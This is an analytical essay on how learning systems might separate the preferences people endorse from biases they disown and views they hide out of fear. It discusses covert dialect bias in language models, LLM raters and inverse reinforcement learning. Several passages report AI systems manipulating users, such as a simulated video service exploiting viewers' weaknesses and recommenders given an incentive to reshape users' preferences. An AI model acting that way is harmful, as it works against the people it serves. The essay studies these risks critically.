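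If so, the Facebook users' racial bias resembles Judith's coolness more than the Twitter users' partisanship does. A partisan who says he enjoys seeing the other side insulted has not disavowed that enjoyment, so the self-disavowal test would have an AI learn it. The result warrants some caution because the re-ranking was exploratory and the algorithm had picked about half of the available tweets for engagement, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce.

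People sometimes engage with posts because they reject them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026) found that X (formerly Twitter) amplifies content that conflicts with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm learns from the replies and serves more of the same. Nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. If it is right, Judith's replies objecting to sneers about the newcomers could fill her feed with more such sneers.

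### What feedback changes in a language model

Language models learn from both conduct and avowed views, in two stages. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text that people wrote for all sorts of reasons, and developers then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examined how the second stage affected prejudices in models that are now several generations old.

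They used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. For $n$ pairs, with $x_i$ the dialect version and $y_i$ the standard one, the association between a trait $t$ and the dialect is

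$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}$$

A positive score means the model links the trait more with the dialect. If "lazy" is twice as probable after the dialect version of a tweet, that pair contributes about 0.69.

Hofmann and colleagues compared these covert associations with the adjectives the models produced when a prompt explicitly named African Americans. GPT-3.5, unlike its predecessor GPT-3, was trained on human feedback. The table shows how favourable each model's five strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

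| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An open mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row improved a great deal, while the second did not change significantly. The covert associations also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models tested convicted 68.7% of defendants when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. Text in other dialects or with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general dislike of non-standard English can't adequately explain it.

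According to the researchers, this happens because common feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. People who compare answers can see that a crude statement about Black people is offensive, and they mark it down. But they are not usually shown two tweets in different dialects and asked whether the writers deserve equal trust, so they don't apply their avowed views to the cases where the bias operates.

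However, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Aligning to What?* by doing the training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, by three feedback methods on data about helpfulness and harmlessness, and measured its associations before and after.

None of the methods changed the covert pattern much. One method trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It raised the scores for traits in tweets with matched meanings by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so nearly every trait moved by about the same amount and their order hardly changed. The changes in overt associations varied far more, with a standard deviation of 0.232. The contrast was weaker for tweets whose meanings didn't match, where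 the covert changes had a standard deviation of 0.201.

The biases in this experiment also differed from those that Hofmann and colleagues had found. Llama 3 linked both very bad and very good traits with the dialect, and neutral ones with standard English. Another small model, from Mistral, had a different pattern, which feedback also left mostly intact. When a prompt named race openly, these models' associations with African Americans were unfavourable, whereas GPT-3.5's were favourable. *Aligning to What?* is therefore better evidence that covert associations resist feedback than that feedback hides them behind favourable overt ones.

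Barnhart and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights, and their data was not aimed at covert bias. When they translated the feedback data into African American English, the associations moved somewhat towards the dialect, but the overall pattern remained. Meta's own version of Llama 3, which had far more training after the first stage, came closer to treating the dialects alike in one setting, but it linked almost every trait more with standard English.

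A model's open answers can conflict with its associations on subjects other than dialect, too. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted psychologists' measures of implicit bias into prompts that test which words a model associates with different groups and how it decides between people. An earlier version, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that GPT-4 showed no bias on three leading benchmarks but showed bias on the new measures. In the researchers' example, GPT-4 responds to the claim that women are bad at managing people by calling it a stereotype without evidence.

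### Newer models

Recent studies suggest that the problem persists. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language* (2026) tested ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers. Nine showed elevated negative associations with African American English in questions about a neighbour, and all ten did in questions about a roommate. For one of the other varieties tested, no model showed elevated negative associations in either setting. Because the developers came from such different regions, the study suggests that the cause may be the web text the models learned from rather than any one developer's training.

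*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found larger gaps when a model judged two tweets together than when it judged each one alone. This could matter for hiring, where applicants compete. The paper also found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found more favourable associations when a prompt named the racial group. Naming a dialect is different from naming a race, but these results are a reason not to assume that explicit prompts always produce polite answers.

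The bias can also affect the reward model, the part of the system that is supposed to represent people's considered judgement. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often gave them lower scores. The dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. If a developer trains a chatbot to score well with such a reward model, the feedback stage may pass on a bias that it was meant to correct.

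Training aimed directly at the bias seems to work better than general feedback. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* proposes training a model to give both versions of a tweet the score it originally gave the standard English one, and reports that this works. But developers first have to know which bias to look for, and a developer who has never heard of the newcomers in Judith's town won't write pairs of sentences about them.

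### A model with a covert bias is not another Judith

Bai and colleagues compare models such as GPT-4 to people who hold egalitarian beliefs but show subtle biases. In the 2024 version of their paper, they add that they don't intend to anthropomorphise the models or to use psychology to speculate about what causes the biases. Their comparison is therefore not a claim that GPT-4, like Judith, has egalitarian views and a reaction that it would like to lose.

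That caution is right. Judith noticed her coolness, was dismayed by it, and would work against it when nobody was looking. GPT-4's answer about women managers and its biased associations are responses to different kinds of prompt, and neither response is a judgment of the other. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a commentary on the research by Bai and colleagues, explains that this kind of training changes a model's responses only to certain inputs, and that the change largely disappears for others. It also warns that researchers have no agreed way of choosing prompts, so a large effect isn't hard to find.

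Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked inside models for the cause. When the context left it unclear whether race was involved, models with safety training were less likely than those without it to represent race in their early processing. The researchers think this stops the safety training from taking effect, and they found that the training made implicit bias worse. Judith's situation is close to the opposite, because she is well aware that the person by the window is a newcomer and can therefore correct herself.

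Barnhart and colleagues raise the possibility that a model's covert biases reflect a truer state of its "moral values" than its open answers do. Psychologists once assumed the same about answers given under the bogus pipeline, a fake lie detector, but a person's admitted reaction and privately stated belief can both be honest. There is even less reason to call one of a model's outputs the true one, since both come from statistical patterns learned from data.

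A model's covert associations also don't show which attitudes the people who wrote its training data had disowned. Hofmann and colleagues think that the models reflect a society in which many white people report positive attitudes while perpetuating racial inequality through what they do. But they also mention online parodies of African American English, whose writers may have meant what they wrote. A model trained on all this text may have learned the same association from Howard's considered hostility as from Judith's unwanted coolness.

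It is just as hard to tell where the favourable answers come from. If Howard and Judith rated chatbot answers for a living, both would mark down an insult to the newcomers, Howard because his employer might see his ratings and Judith because she thinks the insult is wrong. Their ratings would train the model in the same way. Feedback can therefore fail the test in two ways at once, by missing what Howard endorses and by leaving in place what Judith rejects.

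### When a language model does the rating

Developers and social scientists increasingly use language models for rating work that people used to do. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets that people had already labelled. The models made large errors that resemble social desirability, the tendency to give the approved answer, even though, unlike Howard and Pavel, they have no customers to lose.

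Human annotators labeled 67.5% of a set of 280 tweets about abortion as opposing it. The model Zephyr labeled 27.9% that way, and Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9%. All three models labeled many of the opposing tweets neutral. The people who wrote those tweets weren't hiding their views, so a system that relied on such models' labels could lose open dissent before it even tried to recover Pavel's.

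The models missed some hateful tweets and flagged some harmless ones. Human labelers marked 43.0% of the tweets as hateful, while Mistral's estimate was 75.2% because it flagged 60.4% of the harmless tweets. Zephyr's estimate was also 43.0%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. A designer who used Mistral's labels to enforce a limit on hostile preferences would also throw out much ordinary disagreement.

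Kotte acknowledges that the models differ in too many ways for us to conclude that their training caused these errors. The errors on abortion may not come from a bias towards approved answers, because "neutral" is also the natural label for a small model to choose when it can't work out what a tweet means. Results from three models of this size, on one political subject, are also weak evidence about the much larger models that developers now use.

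Language models used as raters can also add preferences that no person expressed. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between comparable items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. On average, the models chose the item described by a language model more often than people did. A reward model trained on such choices in place of human ratings would learn this preference as if people held it.

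Remedies that work on frightened people, such as anonymity, may not help here. One of Kotte's prompts told the models to act as a plain labelling function instead of a helpful assistant, which is perhaps the closest equivalent to offering a model anonymity. With that prompt, Zephyr's estimate of opposition to abortion barely moved, Qwen's rose by about three points, and Mistral's fell by nearly six. The best estimate, 53.9%, came from letting Mistral reason before it answered, but was still more than 13 points too low.

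## How could a learning system apply the test?

A learning system could tell Howard and Judith apart by comparing what they say publicly with what they write anonymously. Howard tells his neighbours that the newcomers are welcome but might write the opposite on an unsigned form, while Judith would write what she says aloud. Anonymity may, however, do little to change how a language model labels tweets.

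### Three readings of one person

Let $e$ be the attitude a person endorses, $s$ the shift that fear of a sanction causes in what she says, and $a$ the automatic part of her reaction that she disowns. A protected report is an answer she gives under conditions, such as anonymity, that ought to remove the fear. Unguarded conduct is what she does when she isn't thinking about how it looks. In the simplest model,

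$$\text{public report} = e + s, \qquad \text{protected report} = e, \qquad \text{unguarded conduct} = e + a$$

Suppose all three are measured on one scale of coolness towards the newcomers, with 0 for none. Howard endorses a coolness of 3 and hides all of it in public, so his $s$ is −3. Judith endorses none, but her automatic reaction adds 3 to the coolness of her conduct.

| | Public report | Protected report | Unguarded conduct |
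|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Judith | 0 | 0 | 3 |

They say the same things in public and act the same way, so only the protected report distinguishes them. Subtracting it from the other two readings gives $s$ and $a$. Plant and her colleagues' experiment had a similar form, but it used a fake lie detector instead of conduct, and each student gave only one of the three readings.

Even if the protected report already equals $e$, the system can still use Judith's clicks, because protected reports are scarce. She may answer twenty careful questions in a year and click on twenty thousand posts. Once the system knows from her answers that her conduct towards newcomers is 3 points too cool, it can correct the clicks and serve what she endorses on matters nobody has asked her about.

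The conduct has to be unguarded, though. Pavel's coworkers are watching when he claps at the festival, so his clapping contains $s$. Better evidence would be whether he skips the festival pages when he reads the local paper at home.

### Where the model breaks

With three readings and three unknowns, the model fits any set of numbers, so a designer can never tell from the data that it is wrong. The designer has to check each assumption separately, because each one leads the system to a different error when it fails.

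| Assumption that fails | Readings | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity removes the fear | Howard: 0, 0, 3 | He disowns his coolness |
| The disowned part stays out of protected reports | Judith: 0, 3, 3 | She endorses her coolness |
| The scales match | Howard: 0, 3, 5 | He endorses 3 points of coolness and disowns another 2 |

If Howard suspects that someone can trace the form to him, he gives the polite answer again and his readings become identical to Judith's. If he half believes the promise of anonymity and writes 1.5, the system treats half of his opinion as a bias he rejects. With poor anonymity, the system therefore misses the views that the first half of the test is meant to recover.

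*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults who use social media, tried another way of reducing the fear. Interviewees put together news feeds for imaginary people, which let them speak more openly. The researchers acknowledge that their answers may therefore reflect less accurately how they think about their own feeds. Howard could pick hostile articles for an invented reader without worrying, but the system would then learn what he thinks someone else wants.

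Judith's readings go wrong if the form asks how she feels around the newcomers instead of how she thinks people ought to treat them. Even a well-worded question may let some of her reaction into the answer. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* points out that direct and indirect measures don't correspond neatly to controlled and automatic responses, so a questionnaire doesn't guarantee a considered answer.

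Behavior is measured in units such as avoided seats, clicks or seconds, while self-reports are measured in points on a rating scale, so someone has to decide how to convert one to the other. A conversion worked out on a harmless subject such as food probably wouldn't carry over to social groups, because people tend to describe a bias against a group as milder than an equally strong preference between foods.

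The model also assumes that a person has one endorsed attitude. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered into immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict. The farmer's son who can't decide whether to take over the farm has commitments on both sides, so his protected report would vary from day to day. Where stigma produced the disavowal, as it did with Martin, even a perfectly protected report will include the stigma in $e$.

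Even if all these assumptions hold, the system needs all three readings from the same person, but the surest way to protect that person is for nobody to know who gave which answer. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) notes that methods for combining what people say with what they do mostly require matched data, but researchers typically collect the two in separate datasets, often by design, and can't match the individuals.

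Averages don't solve this, because two different towns can have the same ones. A town of 50 Howards and 50 Judiths has average readings of 0, 1.5 and 3. So does a town of 100 people who each endorse half of their coolness and disown the other half. Averages might be enough for a housing office, since the total amount of endorsed coolness is the same in both towns, but Judith's own assistant needs to know how much of her coolness she herself endorses.

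### Why conduct alone can't settle it

Protected reports are a lot of trouble, but a mathematical result is an obstacle to inferring people's wants from their behaviour instead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. They assume that the observer already knows her policy, meaning what she does in every situation, perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

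For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. Judith's behaviour on the bus therefore has at least three explanations, all of which predict the same seat every morning. She may want distance from the newcomers and choose the best way to get it. She may want nothing and move out of habit. Or she may want to sit beside them and choose the worst possible means every time.

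When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they show that these three crude explanations are among the simplest in any reasonable programming language. The realistic explanation, in which Judith wants to be fair but has a particular bias of a particular strength, has to specify the bias in detail. They argue, but don't prove, that this makes it more complex. It is also about as simple as the opposite explanation, in which she wants the reverse of everything she actually wants and makes the reverse errors.

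To get any further, the system needs what they call normative assumptions, which are about what people want or how people go wrong and which it can't learn from observation. They think people share many of these, which would explain why we often agree about each other's irrationality. The self-disavowal test is one such assumption. When someone's considered judgement conflicts with her conduct, the system takes the judgement to show what she wants.

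*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) had already shown that, given such assumptions, a system can infer preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements in a simple grid world. The researchers had built the systematic errors into the model beforehand, and even then a few actions often failed to identify a single set of preferences. In Judith's case, someone would first have to tell the system that avoiding newcomers might be a bias.

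A reward function can also fit behaviour perfectly without explaining it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial way to do this, by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the fraction of the time the person takes it. If Judith takes the far seat 80% of the time and the near one otherwise, the far seat gets a reward of −0.22 and the near one −1.61, and the model reproduces exactly how often she chooses each seat. Reward functions that fit equally well can make different predictions when circumstances change, so the paper suggests that experiments on how people behave in different environments could help.

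Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, worked out when experiments help and when they don't. In their model a user chooses repeatedly among several options and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. An observer sees the choices and not the results. If option $k$ succeeds with probability $\mu_k$, the user perceives a success with probability

$$\nu_k = u\mu_k + v(1 - \mu_k)$$

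where $u$ is the chance that he recognises a success and $v$ the chance that he mistakes a failure for one. Suppose a man notices only half of his good meals, and two restaurants serve a good meal 80% and 60% of the time. He will choose between them just as an unbiased man would if they managed 40% and 30%. Someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which man he is watching, however long he watches. The same reasoning should apply to a customer who overlooks half of the good work that newcomers do.

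The observer can do better if the bias depends on what the user already believes. People with confirmation bias, for example, discount bad news about an option they trust. If the observer arranges a long enough run of failures, an unbiased user will give up on the option while a strongly biased one stays with it, so the observer can tell them apart. This method can fail when the bias doesn't depend on belief. A man who overlooks good meals but never mistakes a bad one for good sees the same run of failures as an unbiased user, so the run may not reveal his bias.

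Judith's coolness doesn't seem to depend on what she believes about the newcomers, so it may well be of the harder kind. To run the experiment, her assistant would also have to let her down on purpose, perhaps by sending her a series of bad plumbers. Even if the experiment worked, it would show only that she has a bias, not whether she rejects it.

### Comparing what people do with what they approve

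How many normative assumptions a system needs depends on how cleanly preferences can be separated from biases. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples are enough. Programmers tell the system, for instance, that people are at least weakly rational and that anchoring, where an irrelevant number affects how much someone will pay, is a bias. The system generalises from these examples to something close to our own idea of a bias. It can then interpret psychology papers and novels, which contain a lot of information about what people want.

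In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases overlap too much for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very close to a taste, whereas racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control look quite different from it and from one another. A system that had learned about biases from anchoring might not recognise Judith's bias. Reading more might not help, because a system without a basic grasp of the categories can treat a written statement as one more piece of behaviour. It could predict that Judith will say she wishes she felt differently and still learn nothing about what she wants.

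In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests that the system could also learn from people's judgments of their own actions, since people sometimes disapprove of what they do. If their preferences are the same when they act and when they judge, but their biases differ, then whatever changes between the two is probably bias. He gives racial bias as an example of a bias that differs in this way. He expects the system to still need some labelled examples, though perhaps far fewer, and says that how much the comparison helps is an empirical question.

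Judith's conduct scores 3 and her approval scores 0, so the system correctly attributes the 3-point difference to bias. But if Howard gives his approval where others can see it, his scores are the same as hers, and the system mistakes his opinion for bias and discards it. The proposal doesn't account for the way fear also changes when people switch from acting to judging, so the approval has to be protected from that fear.

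The comparison also assumes that approval reflects what a person wants more closely than conduct does. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, because approval is itself behavior, and no amount of data can show that it deserves more weight than other behavior. The case for that has to come from arguments like Watson's.

### Asking for a considered answer

People may answer carelessly even when their answers are protected. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) is the best-developed attempt to get people to think before a system learns from them. In its first study, 21 people at a Canadian university watched a computer character collect apples and rubbish on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. They had to teach a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour.

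Each participant commented on a few varied examples. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. The participant replied, and could start again if the exchange had changed their mind. Next the system showed the example it was least sure about and asked for another comment. A language model then used the whole conversation to predict how the participant would judge new examples. The conversation took 16 minutes on average.

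The system's accuracy was 68%, where chance would be 50%, compared with 59% for a version given the participant's comments on examples but no reflective conversation. A small neural network trained on 30 of each participant's own labels also reached 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Reflection improved accuracy from 53% to 65%, but the difference was only borderline significant, and a simple network with 30 labels reached 79%. Reflection therefore seems most useful when people differ a lot and the system has few examples from each.

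Neither study involved prejudice, fear or anything else that participants might have disowned. Participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, and several had changed their definition of respect because of the system's suggestions. Some of the measured gain may therefore have come from predicting views that the conversation had helped to form.

A newer experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, given a person's choices, correctly predicted 74% of that person's later choices. Another copy, given the instructions, predicted 71%. With only two past choices, the model predicted as accurately as it did with the instructions. Instructions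 written by an AI worked about as well as the full set of choices, so people seem to have difficulty putting their preferences into words.

This is a good reason not to rely on a paragraph Judith types into a settings page. But the experiment can't show which source better reflects what people endorse, because it scored both against people's later choices. By that standard, an assistant that had learned Judith's coolness would be the best one for her, because it would correctly predict where she sits next.

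Letting users decide which source the system should trust may not help much. Participants picked the better agent for themselves no more often than chance. When instructions and past choices led to different predictions, Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. If Judith told her assistant to ignore who was a newcomer, but her past choices didn't match that instruction, the result could depend on which company's model she used.

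### A steady bias looks like a real preference

Some designers might hope that ordinary quality control would catch disowned attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues check whether raters are consistent, including across related questions, and find that some are not. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor the highest possible harm rating and gave a reworded version zero.

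Judith's coolness toward newcomers would pass every check. She changes seats on Monday and again on Thursday, whichever side of the bus the newcomer is on, and she cuts newcomers short in the shop as well. Her consistency shows that the reaction is real, but not that she stands by it. If she is trying to change, the checks may even make her look less reliable than Howard, because she will be warmer on the days when she remembers to try.

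Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding answers with no opinion behind them, or giving them less weight. In their harm ratings, the less consistent raters judged content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, which helps to explain why removing the most inconsistent ones reversed so many majority verdicts. The filter changed whose views counted as well as how noisy the data were. Filtering out disowned attitudes could also change whose views count, depending on who holds those attitudes.

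### How often would the system delete the wrong thing?

Suppose a classifier sorts hidden attitudes into those people disown and those they endorse but are afraid to express. It classifies 80% of each kind correctly, and the system deletes whatever the classifier marks as disowned. The figures here are invented.

| | Disavowers | Fearful dissenters | Disowned attitudes deleted | Dissent deleted | Share of deletions that are dissent |
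|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 200 | 100 | 160 | 20 | 11% |
| Second town | 50 | 250 | 40 | 50 | 56% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both towns, but in the second town, most of what it deletes is dissent. That happens whenever fearful dissenters outnumber disavowers by more than four to one. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is nine to one. So a designer who reports only the accuracy hasn't shown that the system is safe to use. She also needs to know roughly how common each group is, which list experiments can sometimes estimate without identifying anyone.

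The test would probably do worse in the second town than the table shows. Fear makes dissenters numerous there, and it also makes people distrust a promise of anonymity. If the classifier recognised only half of the dissenters, it would delete 125 of their views along with the same 40 disowned attitudes, and dissent would make up three-quarters of the deletions. A test calibrated where people are relaxed could therefore fail badly where they are afraid and most need it to work.

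### What to do with an attitude that looks disowned

Deleting an attitude is the simplest response and the hardest to reverse. It makes sense when the evidence is strong, or when wrongly keeping a bias would do much more harm than wrongly losing an opinion. In the second town, there is only a 44% chance that a deleted attitude is one its holder disowns. Someone who thinks losing a dissenting view is twice as bad as keeping a disowned one would want that chance to be at least 67%.

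Giving doubtful attitudes less weight is gentler than deleting them. In the second town, the system could weight each attitude by the chance that its holder endorses it, which is 56% for marked attitudes and 95% for unmarked ones. The weighted total would be 250, the true number of people who endorse what they hide. Deleting the marked attitudes would leave 210, including ten that their holders reject. If the designer has the proportions right, weighting is clearly better for a model that pools the whole town's preferences. But it gets every individual wrong. Pavel's assistant would half support abolishing the festival, and Judith's would still steer her away from newcomers, about half as strongly.

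Unlike a pooled model, a personal assistant can ask its user about a hidden preference. It might tell Judith that in eight of her last ten searches she passed over a cheaper tradesman with a newcomer's name, and ask whether she wants it to keep following that pattern. This could also help Frank, who has never noticed that he distrusts his female colleagues.

The risk is that asking shapes the answer. Kanwal and Tran call elicitation "an intervention in preference formation", because people partly form their preferences when asked about them. They cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Asking Judith about the assistant's "unfair" suggestions would practically give her the answer, and asking about her "usual" tradesmen would suggest that nothing was wrong.

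Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a reason a system can't simply adopt a person's own view of her rationality. They cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study they cite, participants sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If Judith's disavowal could change as easily, it would be a weak basis for the test.

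The order of questions gives Judith no reason to think differently about her neighbours, so an answer that depends on it isn't settled. An argument may give her a reason, and part of the purpose of reflection is to let people change their minds for such reasons. The assistant could therefore vary the order and wording, ask again some weeks later, and act only on an answer that stays the same, unless it changed because she had learned something new. In that case, the later answer should count.

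It also matters who asks the question. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommender systems need to know what people want their own preferences to be, and warns that a system trained to maximise engagement has an incentive to change its users, since predictable users are easier to serve. Judith's behaviour would be easier to predict if she stopped minding her coolness, so a company that profits from her clicks has a reason to word the question so that she stops minding.

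### Keeping the attitude as a fact

The system can also keep the attitude as a fact about Judith without making it a goal. Her assistant would record that she rates newcomers' work about a point too low, add the point back when it compares plumbers, and never use the reaction to decide what to show her. This requires a kind of instruction that Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, include among the normative assumptions a system might need. Their example is a person's wish to have the system "remove any unconscious prejudices and fears within me".

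Their main concern, however, is what else a system could do with such knowledge. They simulated a service that offers each user one video a day out of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Each video has five features that people care about, such as its storyline, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between its tricks and the user's weaknesses, the chance that the user finishes it is

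$$P(\text{finish}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant and not an endorsed attitude. Watching is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the user, compared with zero for doing something else. A video that suits the user well ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$) but whose tricks miss ($\Delta_p^2 = 0.5$) is worth 5 to her, and she finishes it 58% of the time. One that suits her poorly ($\Delta_R^2 = 0.3$) but exploits her weaknesses perfectly is worth −20, and she finishes it 74% of the time. The service offers the second.

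Across 150 simulated users, a service that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off, at −2.4 on average. A service that knew just as much but always chose the video that best matched the user's preferences got them to finish only 46% and left them better off, at about +3. Among the services that aimed for completed videos, the one that started out knowing only users' weaknesses did more harm at first than the one that started out knowing only their preferences.

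Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI should learn people's values directly instead of learning their biases and then inferring their values from their behaviour. The simulation is more an illustration of this than a proof, because they assumed that users gain nothing from tricks. Still, it suggests that whether it is safe to store Judith's reaction depends mainly on what the system is for. An assistant that works for her can use it to correct her ratings. An estate agent's recommender could probably use it to sell her a house on a street with no newcomers.

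Their advice also favours learning as much as possible from protected reports. The system then needs $a$ only as a correction, and can keep it from the part of the service that chooses advertisements. But correcting the preference data won't remove a similar prejudice that a language model learned from its original training text, because ordinary feedback leaves those associations mostly in place.

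### Who gets to see the readings

A database of the three readings would be dangerous to almost everyone in it. It would record that Judith recoils from her neighbours, and she could lose a job over this even though she rejects the reaction. Gorman and Armstrong observe that people often look out for systems that use sensitive details such as race, sexuality or medical history, and argue that knowledge of people's irrationalities is dangerous too. The database would also list hidden dissenters such as Howard and Pavel, who are afraid of others learning that they say one thing in public and another in private.

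The safest arrangement depends on the use. A town council that wants to know how many residents oppose the festival doesn't need to link anyone's answers to their conduct, so it can use a method such as a list experiment and keep no names. Judith's assistant does need that link, but it could make the comparison on her own phone, delete her answers and keep only the size of the correction, which she could inspect and switch off. Even that number would reveal something if somebody else got hold of the phone, so she should be able to refuse to have it calculated.

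The measurements also depend on privacy. The model treats protected reports as unaffected by fear, which is true only while people trust the protection. If the council published who had written what even once, Howard and Pavel would give the polite answer on every later form. Their protected reports would then match their public ones, and the system would treat their views as disowned.
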